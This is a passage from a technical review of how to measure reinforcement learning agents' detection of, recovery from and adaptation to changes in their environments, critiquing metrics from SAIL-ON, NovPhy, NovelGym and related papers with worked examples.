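Balloch used both kinds of measure to compare eleven ways of exploring, all built on PPO. Adaptive efficiency is the number of steps an agent needs to reach 95% of maximum performance in the changed environment, so lower is better. The transfer area combines performance before and after the change:

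transfer area = ½ × (final score before the change + average score while adapting).

Half of this measure is the score from before the change, which does not measure adaptation. Balloch includes it so that a method can't look good at adapting merely because it performed badly beforehand.

When the two keys swapped roles, NoisyNets, which adds random noise to the network's weights, took an average of 965,000 steps to adapt, compared with 1.5 million for plain PPO. When a simulated walking robot's thighs became longer, NoisyNets took 1.69 million steps and DIAYN, which trains a varied set of behaviors, took 1.66 million, compared with 3.4 million for PPO. Balloch concludes that randomness and deliberate variety in exploration help most with adaptation. There were exceptions, such as the key swap, where DIAYN was no faster than PPO.

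Results from two changes to lava show how much the choice of measure matters:

| Method | Lava becomes deadly: steps | Lava becomes deadly: area | Lava becomes safe: steps | Lava becomes safe: area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE3 | 896,000 | 0.682 | 20,500 | 0.937 |
| NoisyNets | 963,000 | 0.837 | 75,800 | 0.769 |
| PPO | 2,560,000 | 0.743 | 20,500 | 0.966 |
| DIAYN | 3,650,000 | 0.625 | 58,000 | 0.970 |
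| RIDE | 4,510,000 | 0.763 | 25,600 | 0.950 |
| ICM | 7,580,000 | 0.543 | 20,500 | 0.922 |

RE3, which rewards the agent for visiting a wide range of situations, adapted fastest when the lava became deadly, but ranked seventh of eleven by area. RIDE took five times as many steps and had a larger area. Runs that never recovered could explain this, because the step counts include only runs that converged both before and after the change, while the areas include every run that converged before it. A method that often fails but adapts quickly when it succeeds would therefore have a short time and a small area.

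When the lava became safe, six of the eleven methods tied for first at 20,500 steps, with no variation between runs. This was probably the first point at which their scores were available. The old route around the lava still worked, so an agent could reach 95% of its best score without learning anything. ICM, a curiosity method, was one of the six, although Balloch notes that it did not consistently find the shortcut. DIAYN did well at finding the shortcut but took almost three times as long, because its score had to rise further. DIAYN ranked first on area, by a very small margin.

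### Faster recovery with almost the same loss

*Tracking Drift* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports recovery times and areas for adaptive entropy scheduling. Some reinforcement learning algorithms, such as soft actor-critic (SAC), give the agent a bonus for keeping its actions varied. Adaptive entropy scheduling increases this bonus when the agent's predictions of future reward become less accurate, which often happens after a change, and reduces it when they improve.

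The recovery target is the agent's full pre-change level. Recovery time is a share of the training run:

recovery time = (1 ÷ T) × sum over all changes of (step of recovery − step of change),

where T is the total number of training steps. Averaged over 12 tasks, most of them with simulated robots, scheduling cut SAC's recovery time after abrupt changes from 13.96% to 7.74% of training. It also cut the average for the three other algorithms tested, and recovery was faster in all 48 pairs of algorithm and task.

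The percentages depend on the length of the run and the number of changes in it. A recovery of 100,000 steps is 10% of a run of one million steps but 5% of a run of two million. Because the formula adds up the recovery times for all the changes, 12% could mean one recovery that takes 12% of training or four that take 3% each.

Wang and colleagues also calculate the area under the reward curve for the whole run, including the initial learning. They divide it by the area for ordinary SAC in an unchanging environment, which gives the normalized area. Their drop-area ratio compares each method with itself:

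drop-area ratio = 1 − (area with changes ÷ area without changes).

It is the share of total reward that a method loses because the environment changes. For SAC, with abrupt changes in five robot tasks from the MuJoCo simulator, the measures give different impressions:

| Measure | SAC | SAC with scheduling |
|---|---|---|
| Average recovery time | 11.9% | 6.5% |
| Normalized area without changes | 1.00 | 1.24 |
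| Normalized area with changes | 0.67 | 0.87 |
| Drop-area ratio | 0.33 | 0.30 |

With scheduling, SAC recovered in 45% less time and its normalized area rose by 30%, but the share of reward it lost to the changes hardly moved. The absolute loss rose slightly, from 0.33 to 0.37. Scheduling improved SAC even in an environment that never changed, which means much of the gain in area did not come from better adaptation. PPO also recovered faster in the same tasks, but its drop-area ratio rose from 0.25 to 0.27.

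These results can all be true because the measures use different reference points. An agent has recovered once it regains its old level of performance, but by then an agent in an unchanging environment may have improved further. The drop-area ratio still counts that gap as a loss. The ratio can be negative if an agent earns more reward with the changes than without them. This happened for two of the four algorithms with scheduling in a simple two-dimensional task with abrupt changes.

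### Does old knowledge speed up recovery?

A recovery time alone does not show that an agent used anything it had learned before the change. An agent that erased its memory after the change and relearned the task from scratch would also have a recovery time.

Research on transfer learning, which studies how training on one task affects learning on another, compares an experienced agent with one that starts from scratch. Matthew Taylor and Peter Stone's 2009 survey of transfer in reinforcement learning includes time to threshold, the time a learner needs to reach a score chosen in advance. The benefit of transfer is the time the experienced agent saves. If a new agent needs 500,000 steps to reach the threshold in the changed environment, an experienced agent that needs 300,000 has saved 200,000 steps, while one that needs 700,000 was slowed by its earlier training. The survey's other measures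 include the total reward collected during learning, which corresponds to the area under the learning curve, and the ratio between the two learners' totals.

Comparison with a new learner would help interpret several of the results above. Transfer RL needed 701,760 steps to adapt to the fence and RapidLearn needed 66,400, but a new learner facing the fence with the same sparse rewards as Transfer RL might have needed millions.

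### Does recovery get faster with practice?

DARPA's Lifelong Learning Machines programme, which began before SAIL-ON, also examined whether agents recover faster from a change after going through several earlier ones. *A Domain-Agnostic Approach for Characterization of Lifelong Learning Systems* sets out the programme's metrics, including performance recovery, which measures this by fitting a straight line to an agent's successive recovery times. A falling line means that the agent's recovery is getting faster.

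A SAIL-ON trial can't measure a trend in recovery across successive changes, because it includes only one change and then a reset. Wang and colleagues sum the recoveries, which doesn't show a trend either, since 6%, 4% and 2% give the same total as 2%, 4% and 6%.

de la Rosa, Dusparic and Cardozo (2026), in *Adapting the Behavior of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Changing Action Spaces*, report recovery from each change separately. Their agent, MORPHIN, keeps a table of how valuable each action is in each square of a 9×9 grid. When its rewards shift enough to suggest a change, it starts exploring again and learns faster from surprising results, but it does not erase the table. Every 300 episodes, the experimenters moved the goal to the opposite corner. They repeated the 1,500-episode run 1,000 times and compared MORPHIN with a standard learner whose exploration fades and never restarts.

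| Agent | Episodes to converge after change 1 | After change 2 | After change 3 | Total steps in the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MORPHIN | 135.8 | 175.2 | 167.8 | 23,292 |
| Standard learner | 256.4 | Did not converge | Did not converge | 40,684 |

MORPHIN clearly recovered better than the standard learner, but the standard learner had almost stopped exploring, which made it an easy baseline to beat. The claimed 1.7-fold improvement in learning efficiency is the ratio of the agents' total steps over 1,500 episodes each, so it means that MORPHIN's episodes were shorter on average. It is not a ratio of recovery times, because the totals include the first 300 episodes and all the episodes after each recovery.

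MORPHIN did not recover steadily faster with successive changes. The second change returned the goal to a corner the agent had already learned to reach, yet convergence took 39 episodes longer than it had for the unfamiliar corner. A linear fit to the three convergence times rises by 16 episodes per change. de la Rosa and colleagues show that the table still holds high values for old goals, so MORPHIN seems to have kept its earlier knowledge without becoming faster at returning to it.

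Three points are very few for a trend, and later changes may be harder than earlier ones. The changes in this grid mirror each other, so the recovery times are fairly comparable. In a mixed series, such as a swapped key, then a fence, then a fire, the trend line would also reflect the order of the changes, so an experimenter would have to vary that order between runs.

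## The level reached after recovery, and single combined scores

A quick recovery is of little use if the agent settles at a poor level of performance. Experimenters who estimate asymptotic performance from the last part of a trial must choose its length, and the estimate can depend heavily on that choice.

DARPA SAIL-ON's documentation, written for image, document and activity recognition, uses the last 100 samples. That number would not suit every environment. A NovPhy trial has at most 80 tasks and a Monopoly trial has 100 games, so the last 100 would include tasks from before the change. Holder, Langley and colleagues (2025), in *Introduction to open-world AI*, use the last 10% of the tasks after the change instead. In NovPhy, Gamage and colleagues use the last half, which is 20 of 40 tasks for agents and 2 of 4 for people:

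asymptotic performance = (1 ÷ m) × sum over the last m changed tasks of the share of trials in which the agent passed that task.

(The sum in their printed formula runs from task n − m to task n, which makes m + 1 tasks. Read literally, it would give a perfect agent 21 ÷ 20, or 1.05.)

### When the curve is still rising

An average over the final window can be mistaken for a plateau when the agent is still learning. Suppose an agent's pass rate rises by 2 percentage points per task, from 2% on the first changed task to 80% on the fortieth. Its average is 61% over the last 20 tasks and 77% over the last four. A second agent that passes 65% of tasks throughout would rank higher on the 20-task average, even though the first agent overtakes it at task 33.

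If we split the window in two, the first agent averages 0.51 over tasks 21–30 and 0.71 over tasks 31–40, so it has clearly not settled. A shorter window would be only slightly less precise. With 40 trials and independent attempts, the standard error would be about 0.03 for the last four tasks and under 0.02 for the last 20.

Something similar probably happened in NovPhy. The table compares people to DQN Adapt, a reinforcement learner with an added component for handling novelty. The first-half figures can be calculated from the other two columns.

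| Change | Player | First half of changed tasks | Last half | All changed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magnetic wood | People (4 tasks) | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.58 |
| Magnetic wood | DQN Adapt (40 tasks) | 0.53 | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| Fan | People (4 tasks) | 0.61 | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Fan | DQN Adapt (40 tasks) | 0.51 | 0.73 | 0.62 |

With magnetic wood, DQN Adapt's final level is higher than people's. But the agent's figure comes from attempts 21 to 40, while the human figure comes from the third and fourth attempts. People's pass rate had just risen by 22 points, so they would probably have kept improving. Gamage and colleagues point out that the agent had not matched people within the number of tasks that people were given.

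*NovelGym* records the success rate once the agent meets the convergence test, rather than using a fixed window. The test requires 90% success, so the reported rates range only from 92% to 100%. They are therefore a poor measure of how good the agents could become, and *NovelGym* acknowledges that longer training might bring perfect scores.

### SAIL-ON's ratios

SAIL-ON also compared each agent with a baseline agent, which plays the normal task well but has no means of handling novelty. DARPA SAIL-ON's documentation defines three ratios, each calculated for one trial and then averaged over trials:

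novelty reaction performance = agent's final level after the change ÷ baseline's average before the change

overall performance task improvement = agent's average after the change ÷ (agent's average after the change + baseline's average after the change)

asymptotic performance task improvement = agent's total over the final window ÷ baseline's total over the final window

If the two performances in a ratio are equal, novelty reaction performance and asymptotic improvement are both 1, and overall improvement is 0.5. In this invented example, one image-recognition agent faces the same change twice, each time compared with a different baseline whose accuracy stays constant after the change.

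| | Strong baseline | Weak baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline's accuracy before the change | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Baseline's accuracy after the change | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Agent's average accuracy after the change | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Agent's final accuracy | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Novelty reaction performance | 0.75 | 1.20 |
| Overall performance task improvement | 0.56 | 0.83 |
| Asymptotic performance task improvement | 1.50 | 6.00 |

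Compared with the strong baseline, the agent ends at three-quarters of the baseline's level in the normal world, and by then it is right 1.5 times as often as the baseline. If we change only the baseline, using the weak one instead, the same agent seems to have more than recovered and to be six times as good as the baseline.

Overall improvement is a useless measure when the baseline scores zero. When gravity was inverted in NovPhy, DQN Adapt passed 1% of the changed tasks and Pig Shooter passed 0%, to the nearest percent. If those figures were exact and Pig Shooter were the baseline, DQN Adapt's overall improvement would be 0.01 ÷ (0.01 + 0) = 1, the best possible score. Asymptotic improvement would be undefined because its divisor would be zero.

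Sources use these names for different formulas. Holder and colleagues redefine asymptotic improvement as the agent's performance divided by the sum of the agent's and the baseline's, so equal performance gives 0.5 and the 1.50 in the example becomes 0.60. Their overall novelty reaction performance covers all the changed tasks, not only the last ones. Pinto and colleagues also use all the changed tasks, but divide by the sum of the agent's performance after the change and the baseline's before it. With the strong baseline, novelty reaction performance is 0.75, 0.63 or 0.38, depending on the source.

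The newer form of asymptotic improvement is better suited to averaging over trials. Suppose an agent does twice as well as the baseline in one trial and half as well in the next. The plain ratios are 2 and 0.5, which average 1.25. Swapping the agent and the baseline also gives 1.25, so each appears to beat the other. The newer form gives shares of 2/3 and 1/3, which average 0.5, the value for equal performance.

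The final-level ratios don't show whether the agent learned anything. Holder and colleagues describe "robust" agents, which keep performing after a change because their approach does not depend on the part of the world that changed. A robust agent that scores 0.60 throughout gets the same asymptotic improvement as one that falls to 0.20 and climbs back to 0.60. To distinguish them, the programme also calculated its ratios for the first 10% of changed tasks. If the baseline scores 0.40, the robust agent's share stays at 0.60, while the learning agent's rises from 0.33 to 0.60.

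### Win rates in Monopoly

*Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* defines novelty reaction performance as the agent's win rate after the change divided by the baseline's win rate before it. Its results table gives the win rates themselves, for the agent and for the best competing team in each setting:

| Type of change | Difficulty | Agent's win rate | Best competitor's win rate |
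|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 76.5% | 63.6% |
| New classes | Easy | 71.1% | 58.4% |
| New classes | Medium | 64.9% | 61.9% |
| New classes | Hard | 28.9% | 43.2% |
| New attributes | Easy | 70.5% | 62.3% |
| New attributes | Medium | 94.4% | 68.5% |
| New attributes | Hard | 61.5% | 46.2% |
| New representations | Easy | 75.0% | 58.4% |
| New representations | Medium | 78.1% | 50.9% |
| New representations | Hard | 81.6% | 67.7% |

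The agent led in every setting except hard class changes. (The competitor's two results of 58.4% agree to three decimal places, so one may be a copying error.)

The ratio would make the agent look better than the win rates do. Four identical baseline players would each win 25% of games. Dividing by that figure, the agent's novelty reaction performance under hard class changes is 28.9 ÷ 25, or about 1.16, which is above parity even though its win rate had fallen by almost 48 points. If the baseline's win rate came from games against the agent instead, each baseline player would have won about 7.8% of games, and the ratio would be 3.7.

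Dividing every team's win rate after the change by the same number also leaves the teams' order unchanged, so a team that was better at ordinary Monopoly keeps that advantage. Under medium class changes, the agent's lead over its competitor shrank from 13 points to 3. If the competitor was the same team in both rows, it lost less than 2 points while the agent lost almost 12, yet the agent would still have the higher ratio.

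Win rates also depend on the opponents. When two copies of the agent played in the same games, they won 40.75% and 39.43% of them, about half the agent's usual rate, though neither the agent nor the rules had changed.

### Solutions that work but take too long

*NovelGym* measures how efficiently an agent solves a task, which win rates and success rates do not show. Its measure, post-adaptation efficiency, compares solution times before the environment changes and after the agent adapts. Positive values below mean that the agent became slower.

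| Change | RapidLearn: success after adapting | RapidLearn: extra time | Transfer RL: success after adapting | Transfer RL: extra time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trees need an axe | 1.00 | 116.9 | 0.97 | 63.1 |
| Trader needs more distance | 0.96 | 122.8 | 0.96 | 89.3 |
| Fence around the oaks | 0.95 | 168.7 | 0.92 | 90.9 |
| Crafting table on fire | 0.95 | 142.5 | 0.96 | 103.3 |

RapidLearn adapted to the fence much faster than Transfer RL and succeeded slightly more often afterwards. But its new solution added 78 more units of time to each attempt. It added more time than Transfer RL under all four changes, and neither success rates nor recovery times measure this difference.

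The change in time is most useful when the new environment offers a shortcut. Suppose an agent needs 60 steps to make a pogo stick, and a chest of ingredients makes it possible in 15. An agent that ignores the chest still succeeds every time, but its change in time is 0. That reveals a missed opportunity only if the reader knows that 45 steps could have been saved, because 0 would be a perfect result if the best solution were still as long as before. Dividing the steps saved by the largest possible saving shows how much of the benefit the agent found, which is about 8% for an agent that saves 3.5 of the 45 steps.

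The average depends on how failures are counted. If successful episodes take 100 steps and failed ones count as the full 400, an agent that fails 5% of the time averages 115 steps. Leaving the failures out gives 100, but it makes an agent that solves only the easy layouts look better than it is.

### One score for the whole response

Wibowo and colleagues combine several of these quantities into a shift adaptation score between 0 and 1. They start with the average performance in a window before the change, B, and in a window after it, A. The combined performance F moves A part of the way back towards B:

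F = A − [(1 − A) ÷ (2 − A)] × (A − B).

The other ingredients are the end level E, the recovery time T, the length H of the window after the change, and the recovery gain R, which is E minus the lowest score in that window. Then

shift adaptation score = √(F × E) ÷ [1 + (T ÷ H) × (1 − R) × (1 − E)].

The numerator is a geometric mean, so an agent that ends at zero scores zero no matter how well it did earlier. The denominator lowers the score for slow recovery, and lowers it more if the agent also ends at a low level or has climbed little from its lowest point.

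When the observations changed, DQN had F = 0.644, E = 0.612, T = 127.6 episodes out of H = 150, and R = 0.444. The calculation is:

- numerator: √(0.644 × 0.612) = 0.628
- penalty: (127.6 ÷ 150) × (1 − 0.444) × (1 − 0.612) = 0.851 × 0.556 × 0.388 = 0.184
- score: 0.628 ÷ 1.184 = 0.530

This matches the published score, but the same calculation for PPO gives 0.784, while the published score is 0.733. Each published score is the average of five scores, one per run, which generally differs from a score calculated from averaged inputs. Readers therefore can't reliably check a published score using only the averaged inputs.

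### Different curves, same score

The formula can give very different agents the same score. The four invented agents below all succeeded 90% of the time before the change. The recovery target is 0.90, the window lasts 150 episodes, and the success rates are exact and unsmoothed.

| Agent | After the change | Average success (A) | End level (E) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | Succeeds 80% of the time throughout | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
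| Q | Fails 120 episodes, then succeeds 90% of the time | 0.18 | 0.90 | 0.67 |
| R | Succeeds 60% of the time throughout | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.46 |
| S | Succeeds 20% of the time for 30 episodes, then 60% | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.50 |

P and Q tie, although P is expected to succeed 120 times in the window and Q only 27 times. Q's high final level almost cancels the penalty for its slow recovery. F also raises Q's average from 0.18 to 0.50 because Q did well before the change.

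Scoring S above R is harder to defend. Neither agent reached the target, and R is better than S for 30 episodes and equal to it for the other 120. S scores higher because it fell further and so had more to regain, and the formula reduces the penalty when the recovery gain is larger.

### How the three algorithms rank

In their gridworld, where each run changed one part of the environment while the agents kept learning, Wibowo and colleagues obtained these average scores:

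| What changed | DQN | A2C | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's view shifts by one square in each direction | 0.530 | 0.578 | **0.733** |
| Obstacles start to move | **0.837** | 0.446 | 0.386 |
| The agent starts on another side of the grid | 0.449 | **0.716** | 0.569 |
| The policy's outputs become less precise | 0.756 | 0.736 | **0.777** |
| Rewards have different sizes | **0.657** | 0.605 | 0.544 |

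No algorithm is best on all five scores. Their averages are 0.65 for DQN, 0.62 for A2C and 0.60 for PPO, which don't show that DQN scored more than twice as high as PPO when the obstacles moved. An experimenter who tested only one change would have recommended DQN if that change was the moved obstacles and PPO if it was the shifted view.

Some of these differences may be due to chance. Wibowo and colleagues report that scores varied substantially between runs in several conditions, and that several differences between algorithms were small in comparison. They show the standard deviations only as shaded bands on charts, without giving the numbers. If the standard deviation were 0.2, for example, the difference between two five-run averages would have a standard error of about 0.13. DQN's lead of 0.39 with moving obstacles would then be about three standard errors, while the three scores for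 the less precise outputs would be well within one standard error of each other.

That close result also depends on the formula. DQN had the highest average success after the outputs became less precise (0.867, against 0.820 for A2C and 0.807 for PPO). It also has the largest numerator when the formula is applied to the averaged components. PPO ranks first only because its recovery time is shorter, and its low average before the change probably made a recovery time of 0 easier to achieve.

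In this experiment, ranking the agents by end level alone would have given the same winner for every kind of change. The success rate is an average over 50 episodes, so the end level already covers the last third of the window.

### Should the measures be combined at all?

A single score lets researchers rank agents when no agent is best on every measure. If one agent's performance drops less after the change and another's recovers to a higher level, choosing between them requires weighing the two measures. Fixing the formula before the experiment also stops researchers from later choosing whichever measure makes their own agent look best. Wibowo and colleagues recommend publishing the component measures alongside the score so that readers can apply other weights.

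No experiment can establish that the penalty for slow recovery should be multiplied by 1 − E, or that the end level should count as much as F. Those choices are easier to defend when they reflect the agent's intended use. For example, one could compare P and Q by how many successes each is expected to have while the new conditions last. Over 150 episodes, P would have 120 and Q would have 27. Over 10,000 episodes, if both stay at their final levels, P would have 8,000 and Q would have 8,892. Their totals are equal at 1,080 episodes, so the choice between them depends on whether the new conditions will last longer than that.

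## How the size, visibility and relevance of a change affect the numbers

A short detection delay or a small performance drop can mean that an agent copes well with change, or that the change was obvious or mild. In NovPhy, a DQN agent with learning switched off passed 65% of the later tasks when an object had a new color, and the same kind of agent passed 6% when a fan blew objects sideways. Neither agent could learn, so the gap comes from the changes and the tasks built around them, not from any ability to adapt.

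*Toward Defining a Domain Complexity Measure Across Domains* distinguishes an environment's complexity, the range of situations that can arise in it, from the difficulty that a specific novelty poses there. The room with two keys is a very simple environment, yet swapping the keys cut a trained agent's score almost to zero. To interpret a result, a reader needs to know how large the change was, whether the agent could perceive it, and whether it mattered for the task.

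### Why the altered setting is a poor measure of size

Experimenters can state the size of a change most directly by giving the old and new values of the setting they altered, but these values can be a poor guide to how much the change disrupts an agent. Bercasio, Wong and Dannenhauer (2023), in *Human in the Loop Novelty Generation*, tested changes in VizDoom, a research platform built on the shooting game Doom. Their trained agent won 99.1% of 1,000 normal games. It won 39.8% when the game turned the player by 90 degrees every three turns, and none when the game turned the player by only 15 degrees but did so after every rotation. The agent rotates in steps of 45 degrees, so the 15-degree turn probably spoiled its aim each time the agent tried to correct it.

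The measured size of a change also depends on the units used. *Towards a Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty*, by Boult, Grabowicz and colleagues, discusses this problem for the task of balancing a pole on a cart that moves left and right. Gravity is normally 9.8, and 0.02 seconds pass between updates. Raising gravity to 10.8 is a change of 1, and so is lengthening the interval to 1.02 seconds. The gravity change is mild, but the longer interval leaves the agent with about one action per second. If the interval were measured in milliseconds, the same change would be 1,000.

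For the same reason, adding equal noise to two parts of the interaction does not change them equally. In this task, an attempt fails if the cart moves 2.4 units from the center or the pole tilts by 12 degrees (about 0.21 radians), and the normal pushing force is 10. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 is therefore about 4% of the cart's permitted distance, nearly half of the pole's permitted tilt, and 1% of the pushing force.

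Scaling the noise to each signal's range would not fully solve this, because an agent may rely on one signal and ignore another. The near-optimal agent that Boult and colleagues use gives the pole's angle a weight of 1, its angular velocity a weight of 0.005, and the cart's position and velocity no weight at all, so no amount of noise in the cart's position should alter the agent's choices. Wibowo and colleagues recommend that researchers state the degree of every change they test. Stating it makes an experiment repeatable, but a noise level of 0.1 in the observations is still not comparable with 0.1 in the actions.

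Boult and colleagues avoid raw settings by measuring how wrong the old rules have become. They take situations that occur in the changed world and the action that an optimal agent from the old world would choose. They then compare what the old rules predict with what the new rules produce:

dissimilarity = average distance between the predicted next observation and the actual next observation.

Both sides of the comparison start from the same situation and action, so two runs of the same world have a dissimilarity of zero even if the pole starts at different angles.

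In the cart-pole experiments, dissimilarity grew as either the pushing force or a constant sideways force on the cart moved further from the value the agent assumed. The sideways force lowered the score, and a stronger one lowered it more. Reasonable changes to gravity, pole length or pushing force hardly affected the score, even though the agent's predictions were wrong. A change can therefore cause large prediction errors but have little effect on performance.

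Boult and colleagues use a separate quantity for the effect on performance:

regret = loss from the agent's action − loss from the best available action.

Regret also separates an agent's mistakes from conditions that no agent could handle. If the sideways force exceeds the pushing force of 10, the pole falls whatever the agent does. The score collapses, but the regret under this formula is zero because even the best action fails. Judged only by the drop in performance, the agent would look incapable of handling the change.

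### How far the solutions move

Nikonova, Xue and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Difficulty of Novelty Reaction*, compare the solutions that exist before and after a change. A solution is a sequence of actions that completes the task. For two solutions p and q with n actions each, the gap between them is

d(p, q) = (sum of the differences between corresponding actions) ÷ (n × largest possible difference),

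which runs from 0 to 1. If P_A is the set of solutions in the normal world and P_B the set in the changed world, the distance is

D = [(|P_A| − |P_B|) + sum of the gaps between matched solutions] ÷ max(|P_A|, |P_B|).

The vertical bars denote the number of solutions in a set. Each matched solution is paired with its nearest counterpart, and there are as many pairs as the smaller set has solutions. The calculation handles solutions of each length separately and adds the results. (The printed formula then divides by the larger count a second time. Taken literally, this would keep D at or below 1 divided by that count, which hardly fits published values as high as 0.76, so I use a single division here.)

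Suppose a level has 10 solutions, the change leaves 6, and the matched pairs are 0.25 apart on average. The distance is (4 + 6 × 0.25) ÷ 10 = 0.55. Nikonova and colleagues call a change easy if the distance is 0 or less, medium up to 0.3, and hard above that, so this change is hard.

The two parts of the formula can offset each other. If a change raises the number of solutions from 10 to 20 but moves them 0.8 away from the old ones, the distance is (−10 + 8) ÷ 20 = −0.1, which counts as easy. But a frozen agent would probably fail almost every time, because its old shots no longer work. The distance therefore measures the difficulty of the new world more than the size of the change.

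Nikonova and colleagues estimated the distances by running 50 random agents for 100 episodes on Angry Birds levels with and without each of 12 changes, using 100 levels per change. They then tested agents designed to handle novelty on more than 1,000 levels per change. They numbered the changes but did not describe them.

| Change | Distance | Predicted difficulty | Change in pass rate (points) |
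|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.76 | Hard | −35 |
| 2 | 0.46 | Hard | −13 |
| 10 | 0.43 | Hard | −10 |
| 6 | 0.29 | Medium | −9 |
| 9 | 0.28 | Medium | −17 |
| 5 | 0.26 | Medium | −7 |
| 11 | 0.23 | Medium | −2 |
| 7 | 0.22 | Medium | −19 |
| 12 | −0.03 | Easy | −7 |
| 8 | −0.10 | Easy | −13 |
| 3 | −0.15 | Easy | +20 |
| 4 | −0.16 | Easy | −5 |

On average, the agents lost 19 points under the hard changes, 11 under the medium ones and 1 under the easy ones. Nikonova and colleagues say that the ratings of changes 8 and 11 missed and should be swapped, and suggest that the random agents' luck or the small number of sampled levels may explain the misses. Changes 7 and 9 also fit their ratings badly, since the agents lost more points under each of them than under two of the three hard changes. Sorting the 12 changes by observed loss into groups of the same sizes (three hard, five medium and four easy)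 reproduces at most six of the ratings.

The rank correlation between distance and lost pass rate is about 0.57, which just misses the usual 5% threshold for significance with 12 changes. Without changes 1 and 3, it falls to about 0.28. The method identified the most damaging change and the one that helped, but it ranked the ten in between poorly. This may be because random agents mostly find solutions that are easy to hit by luck, while a trained agent can also use narrow ones.

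### How much the agent must rewrite

A third approach looks for the size of a change inside the agent. Alspector (2021), in *Representation Edit Distance as a Measure of Novelty*, proposes measuring how much of its internal representation an agent must edit to perform well again. The idea builds on a formula from the AI researcher François Chollet:

generalization difficulty = K(new solution | old solution) ÷ K(new solution).

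K(x) is the length of the shortest program that produces x, and K(x | y) is the length of the shortest program that produces x given y. The result is close to 0 if the old solution needs almost no editing and 1 if it doesn't help.

No program can calculate K in general, so Alspector suggests approximations. One of them uses file compression. If Z(x) is the compressed size of x and xy is the two files joined together, the distance between them is

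[Z(xy) − min(Z(x), Z(y))] ÷ max(Z(x), Z(y)).

Suppose an agent's rules compress to 1,000 bytes before a change and 1,100 bytes after it. If the two sets compress to 1,150 bytes together, they share most of their content, and the distance is 150 ÷ 1,100, or about 0.14. If they compress to 2,100 bytes together, they share nothing that the compressor can use, and the distance is 1.

An agent can take a long time to find a short edit. Swapping the two keys changes a word or two in a written list of rules, but PPO needed millions of steps to recover from the swap. The same swap might alter a large share of the weights in a neural network, so one change can have very different edit distances for two agents. Alspector writes that "novelty is in the eye of the beholder" and accepts that edit distance depends on the agent.

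Boult and colleagues calculate dissimilarity using one reference agent, so each change gets a single value that an experimenter can use when comparing several agents. Edit distance is better suited to explaining why a change was hard for a particular agent. There is little evidence for either measure. Alspector illustrates edit distance with hypothetical examples, and Boult and colleagues demonstrate dissimilarity on one very simple task.

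### Changes that nobody can see at first

Some changes are visible immediately, and others only affect how things behave. Gamage and colleagues include a table of human players' results for each of NovPhy's eight changes. It also gives the delays of Datalab, an agent with hand-written strategies.

| Change | Visible without interaction | People: correct trials | People: delay (tasks) | Datalab: delay (tasks) |
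|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted gravity | Yes | 96% | 1.00 | 4.75 |
| Slingshot on the other side | Yes | 100% | 1.02 | 3.47 |
| Storm after the first bird | Yes | 97% | 1.02 | 7.36 |
| New color | Yes | 100% | 1.03 | 7.85 |
| Fan | Yes | 95% | 1.05 | 10.96 |
| Updraft becomes a downdraft | No | 92% | 1.12 | 11.62 |
| Magnetic wood | No | 95% | 1.14 | 5.87 |
| Stronger updraft | No | 90% | 1.19 | 10.11 |

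On average, people took 1.00 to 1.05 tasks to report the visible changes and 1.12 to 1.19 to report the hidden ones, where 1 means an immediate report. If everyone who detected a change reported it within two tasks, 12% to 19% of them needed a second task for the hidden changes and at most 5% did for the visible ones.

The true difference is probably larger, because delay is measured in whole tasks. A player who notices a new color before shooting and one who notices a strange flight path after shooting both get a delay of 1, though counting shots would distinguish them.

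Datalab's delays do not divide in the same way because its detector monitors only the pass rate and does not observe a bright new color or a stronger updraft directly. The detector was still correct most often after the color change, in 65% of trials, probably because NovPhy's changed tasks need different solutions, which can alter the pass rate. A correct report therefore does not show that an agent perceived the color.

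People also passed fewer tasks under the hidden changes (58% to 65%) than under the visible ones (66% to 94%). Gamage and colleagues attribute the low pass rates to tasks that need very accurate shots, and the hidden changes produced many of those tasks. A player might understand the magnetic wood perfectly and still miss, so the lower pass rates do not show that hidden changes are harder to adapt to.

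### The same change in different places

Whether a player can detect a hidden change also depends on where the changed objects are. Pinto, Xue and colleagues (2021) calculate this in *The Difficulty of Novelty Detection in Open-World Physical Domains* for Angry Birds objects that look normal but have a different weight, friction or bounciness. Their method works out which objects a bird can reach, which other objects would move after a hit, and whether that movement would reveal the altered property. For example, a player can detect a block's unusual friction when the block slides, but not when it falls.

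They turn this into two scores. For each shot, let N be the number of objects within reach and n the number whose impact would reveal the change. The share of uninformative targets is

M = (N − n) ÷ N.

If M is below 1, the calculation stops. If M is 1, no shot can reveal the change yet, so the method simulates the shot that would disturb the most relevant objects and calculates M again. The first score is the sum of the M values divided by the number of birds. The second is the number of such shots a player would need before the one that reveals the change, also divided by the number of birds.

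Suppose a level has three birds. At first, none of the five reachable objects would reveal the change, so M is 1. After one shot, one of four reachable objects would reveal it, so M is 0.75. The first score is therefore (1 + 0.75) ÷ 3, or 0.58. If the best second shot hits that object, the second score is 1 ÷ 3, or 0.33. Averaging the two scores, as Pinto and colleagues did, gives a difficulty of 0.46.

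The scores are lower bounds, because they assume a player who knows exactly how normal objects move and notices any deviation. Pinto and colleagues tested the scores against 20 volunteers, who practised on 10 normal levels and then played 15 levels that each contained one of three changes: some pigs fell more slowly, some wood was four times as bouncy, or some stone was five times as hard to destroy.

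Players detected all three changes least often in the levels that the method rated hard and most often in those it rated easy. Every player noticed the slow-falling pigs in the easy levels, and none noticed them in the hard levels. The change and its size were the same in both, so an experimenter could have reported a detection rate of 100% or 0% depending on which level layouts they chose.

The number of shots before detection also mostly increased with difficulty, except for the tougher stone, which players detected with fewer shots in the medium levels than in the easy ones. Pinto and colleagues observed in the 2023 version of the paper that some players had noticed the tougher stone early but used extra shots to confirm it.

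All 15 test levels contained a change, so a player who always answered yes would have scored perfectly. To check for this, the researchers asked players to describe each change. Players failed completely in the hard slow-pig levels, which shows that they were not simply saying yes. A more important limit is that the method does not account for the size of a change. It assigns the same difficulty to doubling an object's mass as to tripling it, although tripling should be easier to notice.

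### Changes that the agent never meets

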